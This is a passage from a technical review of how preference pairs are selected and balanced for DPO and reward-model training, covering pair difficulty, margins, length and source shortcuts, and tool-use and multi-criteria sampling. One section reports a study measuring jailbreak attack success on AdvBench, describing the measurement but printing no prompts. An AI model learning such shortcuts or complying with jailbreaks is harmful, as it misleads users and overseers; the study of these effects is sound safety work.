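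Hard pairs could hurt performance because their labels are wrong. To test this, the researchers reversed the labels of the hardest 40% of the Argilla pairs, but performance still fell when a Mistral model reached those pairs in training. This rules out only the possibility that most of those labels were wrong, because if 30% were wrong, reversing them all would make the other 70% wrong.

A more selective test supports the same conclusion. When the researchers reversed only the UltraFeedback labels that were mistaken according to ArmoRM, the win rate rose by only 0.6 points for Mistral and 0.4 for Llama. However, ArmoRM may have missed some errors, and Gao and colleagues say the most difficult pairs probably include mislabelled ones. In the hardest pair they print, the user asks for punctuation in a short travel headline. The rejected response only punctuates it, while the chosen one adds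 a long description of the ferry route.

They also tried different learning rates and mixed random pairs into each batch of the sorted data. Neither prevented the decline. They favor the explanation that hard pairs exceed the model's capacity. To test it, they trained three sizes of Qwen2.5 on the Argilla data, adding pairs from easy to hard, and fitted a curve to the win rates. Performance peaked at 64% of the data for the model with 3 billion parameters, 71% for the one with 7 billion and 81% for the one with 14 billion.

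Larger models therefore seem able to use harder pairs. But a model that has used more of the sorted data has also trained longer, so the peaks may depend partly on how many updates each size needs. All three models also belong to one family and trained on one small dataset, so 64% and 81% are not general recommendations.

The resulting method, Selective DPO, trains on the easiest half of UltraFeedback in order of difficulty. The table shows its win rates on AlpacaEval 2.

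| Starting model | Raw, DPO | Raw, Selective DPO | Length-controlled, DPO | Length-controlled, Selective DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 12.5% | 28.9% | 15.1% | 27.1% |
| Llama-3-8B | 15.5% | 25.3% | 18.2% | 24.9% |

The paper's headline gain of 9 to 16% is the increase in raw win rate, in percentage points. After correction for length, the gains are 6.7 and 12.0 points. The researchers took the DPO scores from an earlier paper but tuned the learning rate for their own method, so these differences may overstate the effect of selection. The 9.4% drop in their own runs is better evidence that hard pairs can do harm.

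Leaving out hard pairs also lowered the models' scores on GSM8K, a set of mathematics word problems. Mistral scored 30.4% after ordinary DPO but 14.5% after Selective DPO. Gao and colleagues explain that many hard pairs involve mathematics, and that the model often put correct answers in a conversational form that the benchmark did not accept. Because hard pairs are often mathematical, balancing by difficulty can unbalance a dataset by domain. Keeping 60% of the pairs instead of 50% raised Mistral's score to 28.6%. Llama scored six points lower with Selective DPO than with DPO, while Qwen and Gemma lost much less.

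### Keeping the hardest pairs

*Difficulty-Based Preference Data Selection by DPO Implicit Reward Gap* recommends the opposite. The researchers scored each pair with a Llama 3 model already trained with DPO, and kept the 10% with the smallest gaps in implicit reward between the chosen and rejected responses. They argue that a model learns the most from these pairs, because a pair's weight in the DPO gradient falls as its gap widens.

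This argument covers only gaps of zero or more. A negative gap means the scoring model favours the rejected response, and the weight keeps rising as the gap becomes more negative. The paper calls negative gaps undesirable, yet its method ranks them first because it uses the signed gap. If the scoring model disagrees with more than 10% of the labels, every selected pair will have a negative gap. That much disagreement is plausible, since Djuhera and colleagues found that an independent reward model disagreed with 20 to 30% of the labels in the datasets they checked.

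The researchers tested their selection method on four datasets. They used DPO to train Tulu 3, an 8-billion-parameter policy, on the hardest tenth of each dataset, and compared the results with training on the full dataset, a random tenth, and a tenth selected by their version of Gao and colleagues' method. The table shows length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval 2.

| Dataset | Hardest tenth | Random tenth | Tenth selected by Gao and colleagues' method | Full dataset |
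|---|---|---|---|---|
| SHP | 17.92% | 16.58% | 16.58% | 17.84% |
| Skywork | 20.56% | 19.60% | 17.46% | 18.13% |
| UltraFeedback | 18.41% | 17.53% | 16.69% | 18.44% |
| RLHFlow | 19.85% | 18.57% | 18.09% | 18.74% |

Training on the hardest tenth of the data beat training on a random tenth by 0.9 to 1.3 points on every dataset. A win rate of about 18% on the benchmark's 805 prompts has a standard error of roughly 1.4 points, so no single difference is convincing. That the hardest tenth won on all four datasets is somewhat better evidence. On Skywork, even the random tenth beat the full dataset, which suggests that part of the gain there came from using less data.

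The selection had a larger effect on reward models, which the researchers trained from Google's Gemma-2-2b-it. Training on the hardest tenth of a dataset gave accuracy on RewardBench 1.3 to 4.0 points higher than training on a random tenth. Training on the full dataset was still better for three of the four datasets. On Skywork, the hardest tenth scored 9 points higher than the full dataset in the Chat Hard category but 22 points lower on reasoning, where it also scored below the random tenth.

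The very hardest pairs may also have hurt the reward model in this study. Its accuracy was 62.8% when it was trained on the hardest 5% of SHP, 70.6% on the hardest 10% and 71.1% on the hardest 15%. Accuracy stayed between 69.8% and 70.8% for larger shares, including the full dataset. The low score at 5% might come from wrong labels or from having too few pairs, and the paper doesn't report a result for a random 5%, which could help separate the two explanations.

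Scoring the Skywork pairs, selecting a tenth of them and training on that tenth took 83 minutes, while DPO on the full dataset took 126.

### Margins that are too narrow or too wide

A developer who generates the responses can choose the difficulty of each pair instead of filtering a finished dataset. In *Finding the Sweet Spot*, Xiao, Ye and colleagues (2025) had each of four models write 200 answers to every UltraFeedback prompt and scored the answers with ArmoRM. For each prompt, they calculated the mean score μ and standard deviation σ, then picked the lowest- and highest-scoring answers and those nearest to μ − 2σ, μ − σ, μ, μ + σ and μ + 2σ.

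Seven positions give 21 pairs of a higher- and a lower-scoring answer. The researchers made a dataset from each pair of positions and used DPO to train each of the four models on each dataset separately, which produced 84 policies. Because every dataset used the same prompts, the domain shares stayed the same while the margins changed.

They repeated part of the experiment with 400 answers per prompt from Llama-3-8B-Instruct. In the runs below, the chosen response was always the highest-scoring answer.

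| Rejected response | Length-controlled win rate | Raw win rate |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest score | 42.0% | 42.0% |
| μ − 2σ | 49.1% | 50.2% |
| μ − σ | 48.3% | 49.8% |
| μ | 48.2% | 48.8% |
| μ + σ | 42.3% | 38.4% |
| μ + 2σ | 28.4% | 27.8% |

Very narrow margins gave the worst results, but the widest were not the best. Rejected answers scoring anywhere from μ − 2σ to μ worked almost equally well. With 200 answers per prompt, rejecting the answer nearest to μ − 2σ instead of the lowest-scoring one raised the length-controlled win rate from 43.1% to 48.1%.

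Xiao and colleagues attribute the poor result for the widest margins to overfitting, because those pairs produced the lowest training loss. If the scores follow a normal distribution, the highest and lowest of 400 answers lie about six standard deviations apart. A policy can learn to separate such answers without learning what distinguishes a good answer from a mediocre one. The lowest-scoring answer may also be unusual, for example broken or off topic, so the experiment can't separate the effect of a wide margin from the effect of an unusual rejected answer.

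For practical use, the researchers propose taking the best of all the answers as the chosen response and the worst of five random answers as the rejected one. They describe the worst of five as a stand-in for μ − 2σ, but in a normal distribution it averages about μ − 1.2σ. This should make little difference, since μ − σ and μ − 2σ gave similar results.

### Why the recommendations conflict

All three studies used UltraFeedback prompts, and the two that filter finished pairs also used its labels, so the choice of dataset cannot explain the whole disagreement. In Gao and colleagues' experiments, training on the easiest half of the data beat training on the full dataset by 7 to 12 points on the length-controlled win rate. In *Difficulty-Based Preference Data Selection by DPO Implicit Reward Gap*, training on the hardest tenth only matched training on the full dataset. Both studies trained policies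 with 7 to 9 billion parameters, so model size does not explain the difference either, although the models had been fine-tuned differently beforehand.

Their difficulty scores use the same formula but different models. Gao and colleagues trained their scoring models on the dataset itself, so a pair is hard if its label goes against the pattern in the rest of the data. With a fixed outside model, a pair is hard if its label goes against preferences the model learned elsewhere. Suppose the labels in a dataset consistently favor short answers, but the outside model scores long answers higher. A pair won by the short answer would be easy by held-out loss and hard by the outside model's gap.

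This difference may be modest in practice, because pairs that are difficult for one model seem to be difficult for others too. When Gao and colleagues sorted a 7-billion-parameter model's training pairs by a 3-billion-parameter model's losses, the result was only slightly worse than with the larger model's own losses. In the other study, reward models trained on data selected with three different scoring models achieved between 74.9% and 75.9% on RewardBench.

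The comparisons differ more. Gao and colleagues recommend keeping half of UltraFeedback and found that keeping too few easy pairs hurts performance, but the rival study limited their method to a tenth. It also describes the method as preferring pairs with low reward-model uncertainty, which Gao and colleagues' procedure doesn't use. The easy pairs may therefore have scored low because the study tested a weak version of the method. The studies also measured their gains differently. The hardest tenth has its clearest advantage over a random tenth, while the easiest half's advantage is over the full dataset.

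*Small-Margin Preferences Still Matter* divided UltraFeedback into three difficulty levels by the gap between the two responses' ratings, then trained Llama-3-8B with DPO on 5,000 pairs from each level separately. Both the raw and the length-controlled win rates fell as the pairs became harder.

Together with the results of Xiao and colleagues, this supports avoiding pairs with narrow margins in DPO, at least when the margin comes from an outside judge. The case for training on the hardest tenth is weaker, because it rests on gains of about one point over random selection and a large loss in reasoning for one reward model. A direct test would rank one dataset by a single measure, then train the same model separately on each tenth and on a random tenth.

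### Removing easy prompts in reinforcement learning

In reinforcement learning, developers often remove the easiest prompts instead. For the 7-billion-parameter Think version of Olmo 3, which writes out its reasoning before it answers, Ettinger and colleagues dropped prompts that the model already solved more than 62.5% of the time. They skipped this step for the Instruct version.

Removing easy prompts makes sense because the model learns from differences in score between answers to the same prompt. The policy writes a group of answers to each prompt, and the algorithm raises the probability of those that score above the group's average and lowers the probability of those that score below it. If the answers are all right or all wrong, every score equals the average and the model learns nothing from the prompt. With a solve rate of p and independent attempts, the chance of this happening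 in a group of eight answers is p⁸ + (1 − p)⁸.

| Solve rate | Chance that a group of eight gives no signal |
|---|---|
| 5% | 66% |
| 50% | 0.8% |
| 62.5% | 2.4% |
| 90% | 43% |
| 95% | 66% |

Prompts just above the cutoff still give a signal most of the time, so the filter also removes some useful prompts. Ettinger and colleagues also discarded groups with identical rewards during training and refilled the batch with others. This second filter catches prompts that are too hard as well as too easy, and it adapts as the model improves.

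Evidence for removing easy prompts is not evidence for removing easy preference pairs, because a solve rate measures something different from the difficulty of a pair. A solve rate is how often a given model solves a given prompt. A program can often check the answers, so a hard mathematics problem can usually be graded reliably. If the model never solves it, training on it wastes computation but doesn't mislead the model. A hard preference pair, however, has a fixed label that may be wrong, and DPO gives the pair more weight the more strongly the model disagrees with that label.

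Olmo 3 combines hard prompts with easy pairs. For the Think version's DPO stage and part of the Instruct data, the developers paired answers from Qwen3 32B with deliberately weak ones from Qwen3 0.6B. Further fine-tuning on the larger model's answers alone had made Olmo 3 worse, but it still learned from the contrast between those answers and the weak ones.

Some difficulty filters also select for length. For offline reinforcement learning on mathematics, *PCL-Reasoner-V1.5* (2026) excluded questions whose eight stored answers were all correct or averaged fewer than 32,000 tokens. Long answers can indicate hard problems, but a model trained only on questions with long answers gets few examples where a short solution is enough.

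### Whether easy pairs strengthen shortcuts

Selecting pairs by a model's confidence can reinforce whatever shortcut that model uses. Suppose the longer response is chosen in 60% of pairs, and the scoring model adds 0.41 to the margin when the chosen response is longer and subtracts 0.41 when it is shorter. Let the rest of the margin be normally distributed with mean 1 and standard deviation 1, regardless of length.

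| Pairs kept | Longer response wins |
|---|---|
| All | 60% |
| Half with the largest margins | 75% |
| Tenth with the smallest margins | 26% |

The selection removes many of the pairs that contradict the shortcut, because the scoring model gives them small margins. Keeping only the pairs with the smallest margins has the opposite effect and could train a model to penalize length. If the scoring model had no length preference, neither selection would change the 60%.

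Singhal and colleagues' results agree with this account. Their reward models' confident predictions followed length, and models trained without the confident pairs, which are the easy ones, relied on length less. None of the three selection papers measured whether training only on easy pairs makes a reward model rely on length more.

Gao and colleagues acknowledge that Selective DPO tends to favour longer responses, and suggest that a bias in the data may be responsible. But they found that the difference in length between the chosen and rejected responses hardly varied across levels of held-out loss. The longer response therefore doesn't seem to have been chosen much more often in the easy pairs than in the rest, although averages and overlapping distributions could hide such a difference.

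The win rates still suggest that the policy's answers became longer. With Mistral, ordinary DPO's raw win rate was lower than its length-controlled win rate (12.5% against 15.1%), while Selective DPO's was higher (28.9% against 27.1%). *Small-Margin Preferences Still Matter* repeated the comparison with GPT-4.1 as the judge and found a much larger difference.

| Starting model | Method | Raw win rate | Length-controlled win rate |
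|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | DPO | 16.77% | 9.37% |
| Llama-3-8B | Selective DPO | 30.43% | 8.85% |
| Mistral-7B | DPO | 4.72% | 5.14% |
| Mistral-7B | Selective DPO | 5.47% | 3.91% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | DPO | 3.60% | 2.38% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Selective DPO | 5.59% | 3.12% |

For Llama, Selective DPO nearly doubled the raw win rate but did not improve the length-corrected one. Mistral showed a smaller version of the same pattern, while Qwen improved on both measures. The size of the effect is uncertain because these researchers were promoting a rival method and their scores are far below those in the original paper. Neither paper reports the average length of the policies' answers, so it is unclear whether the answers grew longer. Xiao and colleagues also report win rates without answer lengths.

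*Difficulty-Based Preference Data Selection by DPO Implicit Reward Gap* reports the lengths of the selected training responses but not of the trained policies' answers. In the full Skywork dataset, chosen responses average 2,057 tokens and rejected ones 2,337, compared with 2,198 and 2,506 in the hardest tenth. Responses in the hardest tenth are about 7% longer, but rejected responses are about 14% longer than chosen ones in both sets, so the selection did not noticeably change the length imbalance.

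The researchers also checked whether the benefit came simply from longer text. A reward model trained on the longest tenth of the pairs reached 73.0% on RewardBench, compared with 71.9% for a random tenth and 75.9% for the hardest tenth, so length could explain about a quarter of the gain over random selection. Dividing each response's implicit reward by its length before computing the gap lowered accuracy to 74.2%.

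A confidence score can also reflect shortcuts other than length. In the three easiest Argilla pairs that Gao and colleagues print, every rejected answer imitates an excited child, with interjections such as "giggle" between the sentences. A model could rank all three correctly by recognising that style, without checking whether either response answers the question. In one of the hardest pairs, the preferred answer is similarly excited and the rejected one is a plain "Yes." Dropping that pair probably removes a bad label, but it also removes a counterexample to the pattern that excited answers are rejected.

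### One range or fixed shares

All the selections above favour one part of the difficulty range. A developer could instead keep pairs from every level and set each level's share, for example by drawing a quarter of the data from hard pairs and the rest from easy and medium ones. This would limit the influence of hard pairs without removing all the examples that contradict an easy rule.

None of these studies tested such quotas. Their random subsets include all difficulty levels, but in the proportions of the original dataset. About half of the UltraFeedback pairs have a rating gap below one point, so a random subset contains many pairs that are hard by that measure. Results from such a subset don't show what would happen if hard pairs made up a quarter or a tenth of it.

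Changing the order of the pairs is not a substitute for balancing them by difficulty. Gao and colleagues mixed random pairs into batches of sorted data, which exposed the model to several difficulty levels at once but did not set how much each level contributed over the whole run.

MixDPO, the method proposed in *Small-Margin Preferences Still Matter*, keeps pairs of every difficulty level but trains on the hard ones differently. It applies DPO to the easier pairs in order of difficulty, then fine-tunes the model to imitate the chosen responses in the hard pairs. This fine-tuning doesn't use the rejected responses, so a nearly arbitrary preference between two good answers does less harm.

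Researchers treated the 7,387 UltraFeedback pairs with the smallest rating gaps as hard. Their method raised Llama-3-8B's length-controlled win rate from 9.37% with DPO to 14.42%, but the model's win rate on Arena-Hard, another set of chat prompts, fell from 20.4% to 16.6%. Training the model to imitate the chosen responses in the hard pairs gave a better length-controlled result than dropping those pairs.

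The result also depended heavily on the cutoff between pairs used for DPO and pairs used for imitation. When the researchers extended imitation to about half of the dataset, the length-controlled win rate fell to 3.80%, almost the same as before preference training. Moving the cutoff changed the number of pairs in both groups, so this experiment doesn't identify the best share of hard pairs either.

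## Shortcuts tied to domain or source, and balancing several attributes at once

Balancing one attribute over a whole dataset can hide opposite preferences in different domains. Suppose the longer answer wins 700 of 1,000 pairs in one domain and 300 of 1,000 in another. The longer answer then wins 1,000 of the 2,000 pairs overall, so the length-heuristic accuracy is 50%. A reward model learns no length bonus from these pairs if it can't tell the domains apart. If it can, it lowers its average loss from 0.693 to 0.611 by adding ln(700/300), or about 0.85, to the longer answer's score in the first domain and subtracting the same amount in the second.

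The model doesn't have to recognise the domains perfectly. If it classifies 80% of pairs correctly, the longer answer wins 62% of the pairs it assigns to the first domain, which supports a length bonus of 0.49.

Policy training can then amplify both preferences. With a penalty weight of 0.1, a bonus of 0.85 multiplies the odds of the long answer by about 4,800 in the first domain, and the length penalty in the second domain multiplies the odds of the short answer by the same factor. The average length over both domains might not change, so a developer who checks only that average could miss the problem.

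Pooled balance also depends on each domain's share of the data. If the developer later takes 1,500 pairs from the first domain and 500 from the second, the longer answer wins 1,200 of the 2,000 pairs, or 60%. If each domain is balanced separately, the pooled data stays balanced whatever the shares are.

### When a difference between domains is a shortcut

People may prefer long answers in one domain and short ones in another. Someone who asks for a travel plan usually wants more text than someone who asks for a date. If the 70% and 30% reflect these preferences, a developer who balances each domain separately discards 800 of the 2,000 pairs and removes a preference that the model should learn.

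The difference is a shortcut if it comes from how the developer collected the data. For instance, a language model that favours long answers may have labelled the first domain, while hurried annotators who favoured short ones labelled the second. The reward model would then learn the labellers' length preferences as if they depended on the subject of the prompt.

A developer can test these explanations by having both groups label a sample from each domain. If both groups choose the longer answer 70% of the time in the first domain and 30% in the second, the difference comes from the domains. If one group chooses it 70% of the time in both domains and the other group 30%, the difference comes from the labellers. The same models should write the answers in both domains, because longer answers may also win more often where a better model wrote them.

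A real preference can become a shortcut on new prompts. If people prefer longer answers in one domain, and a model identifies that domain by its conversational tone, it may also reward length when someone asks a medical question in that tone.

### Refusals that win in one dataset and lose in another

Movva, Milli and colleagues (2026), in *What's In My Human Feedback?*, compared preferences in seven datasets without choosing the attributes in advance. They converted each response into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and subtracted one embedding from the other in each pair. They then trained a sparse autoencoder, a small network that describes its input with only a few active features, to find 32 recurring differences in each dataset. On average, four of these were active in each pair.

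A language model read five pairs in which a feature was strong and described the feature in words. A second model applied that description to 300 other pairs, and the researchers kept the feature only if the second model's judgements correlated significantly with the feature's values. They then estimated how each feature affected a response's chance of winning against another of equal length. They had removed questions with objectively correct answers, such as mathematics and code.

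The table gives some of the results. Each figure is a response's predicted win rate when it has more of the feature than its rival, minus its predicted win rate when the rival has more.

| Dataset | Feature | Difference in win rate |
|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF (Anthropic's dialogue data) | Complies with a violent or illegal request instead of refusing | −14 points |
| Chatbot Arena | Refuses the user's request | −31 points |
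| PRISM (conversations on contested topics) | Gives no personal opinion on a controversial topic | −14 points |
| Community Alignment (conversations about values) | Emphasises environmental sustainability | −34 points |
| Reddit | Uses informal language or slang | +7 points |

Refusals tend to win in HH-RLHF and lose in Chatbot Arena. Because the researchers put the responses in random order, the 31-point difference in Chatbot Arena means that the refusing response wins about 34.5% of the time and the other response 65.5%. A reward model would learn a penalty of about 0.64 from these odds. In HH-RLHF, the response that refuses a violent or illegal request wins about 57% of the time, which supports a bonus of only 0.28.

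The HH-RLHF figure may understate how often refusals win such comparisons in safety data, where one might expect them to win nearly every time. The descriptions match the features only loosely, with an average correlation of 0.33 across all features and datasets. The features also don't take the prompt into account, although whether a refusal is right depends on the request. In HH-RLHF, the features achieved only 30% of a trained reward model's improvement over guessing, compared with 93% in Chatbot Arena.

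Mixing these two datasets would produce a case like the example at the start of this section. With equal numbers of such pairs from each, refusals would win about 46% of the time, which looks nearly balanced. A reward model that recognised the source from the style of the prompts or answers could still learn to reward refusals in one kind of conversation and penalise them in the other. Movva and colleagues warn that mixing datasets may encode contradictory signals. They found that flippant jokes raise a response's chance of winning on Reddit and Chatbot Arena but lower it in HH-RLHF.

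The sources differ in which preferences they can reveal as well as in the preferences themselves. PRISM and Community Alignment both instructed annotators to start conversations about values. PRISM's responses came from 21 language models and differed mainly in style, tone and willingness to answer. Community Alignment asked one model for four responses with diverse values, and these differed more in content. If both responses in every pair are equally formal, no method of balancing can show whether people prefer formality.

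The penalty for sustainability shows how a reasonable judgement can turn into a shortcut. Three quarters of the Community Alignment annotators described themselves as politically centrist or left-leaning, so hostility to environmental concerns probably doesn't explain it. Movva and colleagues read examples and concluded that the topic was usually irrelevant to the question. But a reward model might learn to penalize it everywhere, including in answers to people who ask how to reduce their emissions. Adding prompts for which sustainability matters would teach the model this distinction better than balancing the existing pairs would.

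For Chatbot Arena, the researchers tested whether the labels caused the preference. In the pairs with the strongest refusal feature, one response typically refused a harmful request, as it should, and the other complied. The researchers reversed the labels of up to 1,000 of these pairs and trained 3-billion-parameter reward models with and without the change. On the safety part of RewardBench 2, a harder successor to RewardBench, accuracy rose from 8.9% to 46.2%, where guessing would score 25%. Accuracy on the other parts stayed within the original model's 95% interval.

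The prompts and responses stayed the same, so this is strong evidence that a small group of labels can determine how a reward model treats an entire domain. The original labels were not necessarily mistakes. They may accurately record what visitors to the website liked, though the developer may not want an assistant to learn those preferences. A test on harmless requests that resemble harmful ones would show whether the model trained on the new labels had learned to recognise harm or merely to reward refusal.

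### Chosen and rejected answers from different models

The source of a response can predict the label even better than its length or tone. If one model writes every chosen response and another writes every rejected one, picking the first model's style gives the right label every time. A larger bonus for that style always fits the data better, so a policy can lower its DPO loss almost to zero by learning to tell the two styles apart.

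Wang, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested how such pairs affect safety in *More is Less*. They fine-tuned six models from the Llama, Mistral and Qwen families, each with 7 or 8 billion parameters, on 100,000 general and safety examples. They then trained each model with DPO on seven sets of pairs built from the same 10,000 prompts in SafeRLHF, a public safety dataset.

To measure safety, they gave each model jailbreaking prompts from AdvBench, a collection of harmful requests. GPT-4o rated the harmfulness of 100 responses per model from 1 to 5, and a rating of 5 counted as a successful attack. The table shows the average and range of the attack success rate across the six models.

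| Chosen response | Rejected response | Average attack success | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human-preferred response from SafeRLHF | The trained model's own | 56.5% | 31–69% |
| A larger model's | The trained model's own | 54.8% | 33–69% |
| GPT-4o's | The trained model's own | 53.8% | 30–66% |
| Best from six small models | Worst from the same six | 28.3% | 3–45% |
| Human-preferred response from SafeRLHF | Human-rejected response from SafeRLHF | 25.7% | 4–41% |
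| Best from all 11 models | Worst from the same 11 | 22.2% | 4–39% |
| Best of the trained model's own | Worst of its own | 14.3% | 1–29% |

A reward model picked the responses that the table calls best and worst. The three sets in which the source alone determined the label gave the worst results. Models trained only on their own responses were the safest in all six cases.

The two rows with human-preferred responses from SafeRLHF allow the closest comparison, because they differ only in their rejected responses. Replacing the human-rejected responses with the trained model's own responses raised the success rate for every model, and raised the average from 25.7% to 56.5%.

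The training curves are consistent with a shortcut. When GPT-4o's responses were the chosen ones, the loss fell close to zero within the first few steps, and a linear classifier could separate the chosen from the rejected responses almost perfectly. Once a pair has a margin of 5, its weight in the gradient is below 1%, so the policy can learn little more from it about why one response is safer. When both responses came from the trained model, the classifier's scores overlapped and the loss fell slowly.

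Across all the models and datasets, attack success was lowest when the classifier could separate the two groups moderately well, rather than when they overlapped perfectly. Wang and colleagues suggest that almost inseparable pairs may carry too weak or inconsistent a safety signal.

They then tried to remove individual cues from the pairs with human-preferred winners and self-generated losers. The initial success rate was 51%. It was 49% when they matched the average lengths of the chosen and rejected responses, 60% when they removed formatting artefacts, and 53% when they kept only pairs whose responses were equally relevant to the prompt. With 100 responses per test, each figure has a standard error of about five points, so none of these changes is clearly different from zero.

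A model's style has many correlated features, so after one is balanced, the others are still enough to identify which model wrote a response. A developer can address this more directly by having each model supply both preferred and rejected responses. Choosing the best and worst responses from a common pool partly does this, although the strongest model's responses may still be preferred most often.

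Shortcuts may not explain the whole difference in safety. In the three worst sets, nobody checked whether the chosen response was safer than the rejected one. The trained models had already learned from 50,000 safety examples, so many of their "rejected" responses may have been acceptable refusals, and DPO would have made such refusals less likely. The researchers describe a version in which a reward model re-ranks GPT-4o's and the trained model's responses. This version could help separate mislabelling from style, but they don't include it in their full table of safety results.

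The ranking also depends on the measure. Under a cruder test that looks for stock refusal phrases, attacks succeeded on average 54% of the time against models trained on their own responses and 36% of the time against those trained on the pool of 11. Average scores on five general benchmarks, which cover areas such as common-sense reasoning and factual knowledge, hardly differed between datasets. Those benchmarks mostly test knowledge, so they are poorly suited to detecting a shortcut in how a model responds to harmful requests.

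Pairs of responses from a strong and a weak model are not always harmful. Olmo 3's developers used them successfully, but both responses came from Qwen3 models, not from the model being trained. That model therefore had less to gain from simply moving away from its own style.

### How ToolRM fills its groups

Developers can control several attributes at once by dividing the data into cells, each defined by a combination of attribute values. Li, Tu and colleagues (2025) did this in *One Model to Critique Them All* for ToolRM, a family of reward models that judge tool calls. A tool call is a structured request from a language model to another program, such as a flight search with a date and a destination.

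Five language models answered tasks from seven public datasets. A rule scored each answer from 0 to 1 against a reference, mainly by how many of the tool calls' arguments matched. The researchers discarded a task if all five answers were perfect or none was, then paired answers with different scores. The preference intensity of a pair is the difference between its two scores.

Their method, balanced multi-dimensional sampling, divides intensity into ten bins of width 0.1 and crosses these with the seven sources, giving up to 70 groups. Within each group, the pairs with the most complex tasks come first, where complexity is the number of tool calls plus the number of their arguments.

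The algorithm goes through the groups from smallest to largest. At each group, it divides the remaining quota by the number of remaining groups, and takes the whole group if it is no larger than the result. At the first group that is too large, it splits the remaining quota evenly among that group and all the larger ones.

Suppose there are three groups of 50, 200 and 1,000 pairs, and the developer wants 600.

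| Step | Remaining quota | Even share | Group size | Pairs taken |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 600 | 200 | 50 | 50 |
| 2 | 550 | 275 | 200 | 200 |
| 3 | 350 | 350 | 1,000 | 350 |

The result is the same as capping each group at 350 pairs. The algorithm finds the cap that produces the required total. The largest group's share falls from 80% to 58%, and the smallest group's rises from 4% to 8%, without repeating any pair.

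As the quota grows, the small groups run out and the sample becomes less balanced and more like the original data. A quota of 150 would give 50 pairs from each of the three groups, but a quota of 1,000 would give 50, 200 and 750.

Li and colleagues tested the method by training one 4-billion-parameter model on 30,000 balanced pairs and another on 30,000 random ones. They measured accuracy on their own tool-use benchmark of 2,983 comparisons, counting a comparison as correct only if the model chose the right answer in both presentation orders.

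| Training data | Accuracy over all comparisons | Average of nine categories |
|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 57.59% | 69.33% |
| Random sample | 67.24% | 74.28% |
| Balanced sample | 71.87% | 79.77% |

The balanced sample therefore accounts for 4.6 of the 14.3 points gained. The test is large enough that chance in the choice of questions is unlikely to explain this, but each kind of training run in the table was done only once.

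Balance may not have caused the gain, because the method also selects more complex tasks. The average complexity was 5.83 in the balanced sample and 4.43 in the random one. A third model trained on random pairs from within each balanced group would separate the effect of balance from that of complexity.

The researchers also varied the size of the balanced sample from 10,000 to 40,000 pairs and got the best result with 30,000. They attribute the decline beyond 30,000 to falling complexity, since a larger sample has to include simpler tasks. But larger samples from this algorithm are also less balanced, so this experiment doesn't separate the effects of complexity and balance either.

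ToolRM's sampling keeps pairs with both narrow and wide margins and limits the share of each, which is close to the difficulty quotas that the studies of easy and hard pairs didn't test. But it balances only the share of each kind of pair, and it doesn't balance by which model wrote each answer. If one of the five models usually writes the preferred answer, the reward model can still learn to favour that model's style.

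The researchers did balance the position of the winning answer. ToolRM reads both answers together, so it could learn to choose whichever comes first. The researchers swapped the order of the answers in a random half of the examples, which removes this shortcut without discarding any data. An earlier version that scored one answer at a time had learned to imitate the distribution of scores in its training data instead of analysing the answers.

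### Equal coverage of 15 criteria in STAGE

Crossing attributes becomes impossible when a dataset has many that overlap. Tong, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *STAGE*, faced this problem in reinforcement learning with 15 criteria, including accuracy, creativity, ethical compliance and sensitivity to numbers. Their method adds the criteria to the reward one at a time and needs prompts that test all of them.

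The researchers collected prompts from ten public sources covering subjects such as mathematics, safety, medicine and creative writing. A language model marked which of the 15 criteria each prompt could test. A mathematics problem, for example, can reveal differences in reasoning but is of little use for judging ethical compliance. They then chose 20,000 prompts so that about the same number tested each criterion.

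If the average prompt tests three criteria, each criterion should have 20,000 × 3/15 = 4,000 prompts. These groups overlap, so they are not strata in the usual sense. Splitting the prompts by every combination of criteria would create 2¹⁵ = 32,768 cells, more than there are prompts. Matching only the total for each criterion avoids having more cells than prompts.

Exact equality may still be impossible. If every prompt that tests numerical sensitivity also tests accuracy, the accuracy total can't be smaller than the numerical total, and the two are equal only if the developer leaves out every prompt that tests accuracy but not numerical sensitivity. The result also depends on the labelling model, which may mark a criterion as relevant too often or too rarely.

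The paper does not test the value of this sampling. On 16 benchmarks, STAGE raised the average score of a small Qwen model from 32.78 to 44.81, compared with 39.32 for the best alternative. But that alternative also used reinforcement learning on the same 20,000 prompts, so the prompts' balance can't explain STAGE's lead over it. Testing the sampling would require a comparison with a random sample from the ten sources.

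Equal numbers of prompts don't give the criteria equal influence either. STAGE introduces some criteria earlier than others and gives more weight to those on which a response scores poorly.

Strict conditions on many attributes can eliminate most of a dataset. In another experiment in the paper, Tong and colleagues tried to reproduce an earlier method that keeps a pair only if the chosen response is at least as good as the rejected one on every criterion. They generated 16 responses to each of the 20,000 prompts, which allows up to 2.4 million comparisons, but fewer than 2,000 training pairs remained after this filter and their other sampling constraints.

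To restore the size of that dataset, they used a model with 235 billion parameters to write all the chosen responses and one with 0.6 billion to write all the rejected ones. The new dataset had 20,000 pairs, but the source of a response now always predicted its label. The same kind of pairing gave poor results in *More is Less*, although here the small model was also the starting point for training and the benchmarks covered more than safety.

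### When cells have too few pairs

A much smaller design can have the same problem. Six domains, five bins for the difference in length and three levels of difficulty make 6 × 5 × 3 = 90 cells. A dataset of 20,000 pairs has about 220 per cell on average. Dividing each cell by four sources would make 360 cells, with about 56 pairs each on average.

Rare combinations of attributes have far fewer pairs. In a dataset of 20,000 pairs, if a domain supplies 5% of the pairs, a length bin 10% and a difficulty level 20%, and these attributes are independent, only 0.1% of the data, or 20 pairs, has all three. If large length differences are rare in that domain, there may be no such pairs.

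Small cells are a problem for both kinds of balance. To give the cell of 20 pairs the same influence as an average cell, the developer has to count each pair 11 times, including any mislabeled ones. To balance the labels, the developer has to estimate how often the longer response wins. With 20 pairs, that estimate has a standard error of 11 percentage points, so a result of 12 wins to 8 is almost no evidence that annotators prefer longer responses.

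Discarding pairs until every cell is exactly even would remove a lot of data because of chance alone. Even if longer and shorter responses are equally likely to win, the difference between their win counts averages 3.5 in a cell of 20 pairs, or 18% of the cell. In a cell of 220 pairs, it averages about 12, or 5%.

One remedy is to merge neighbouring cells until each has a minimum number of pairs, such as 100. A developer might combine two adjacent length bins within the same domain, or treat medium and hard pairs as one level. Merging makes the estimates more stable and the weights less extreme.

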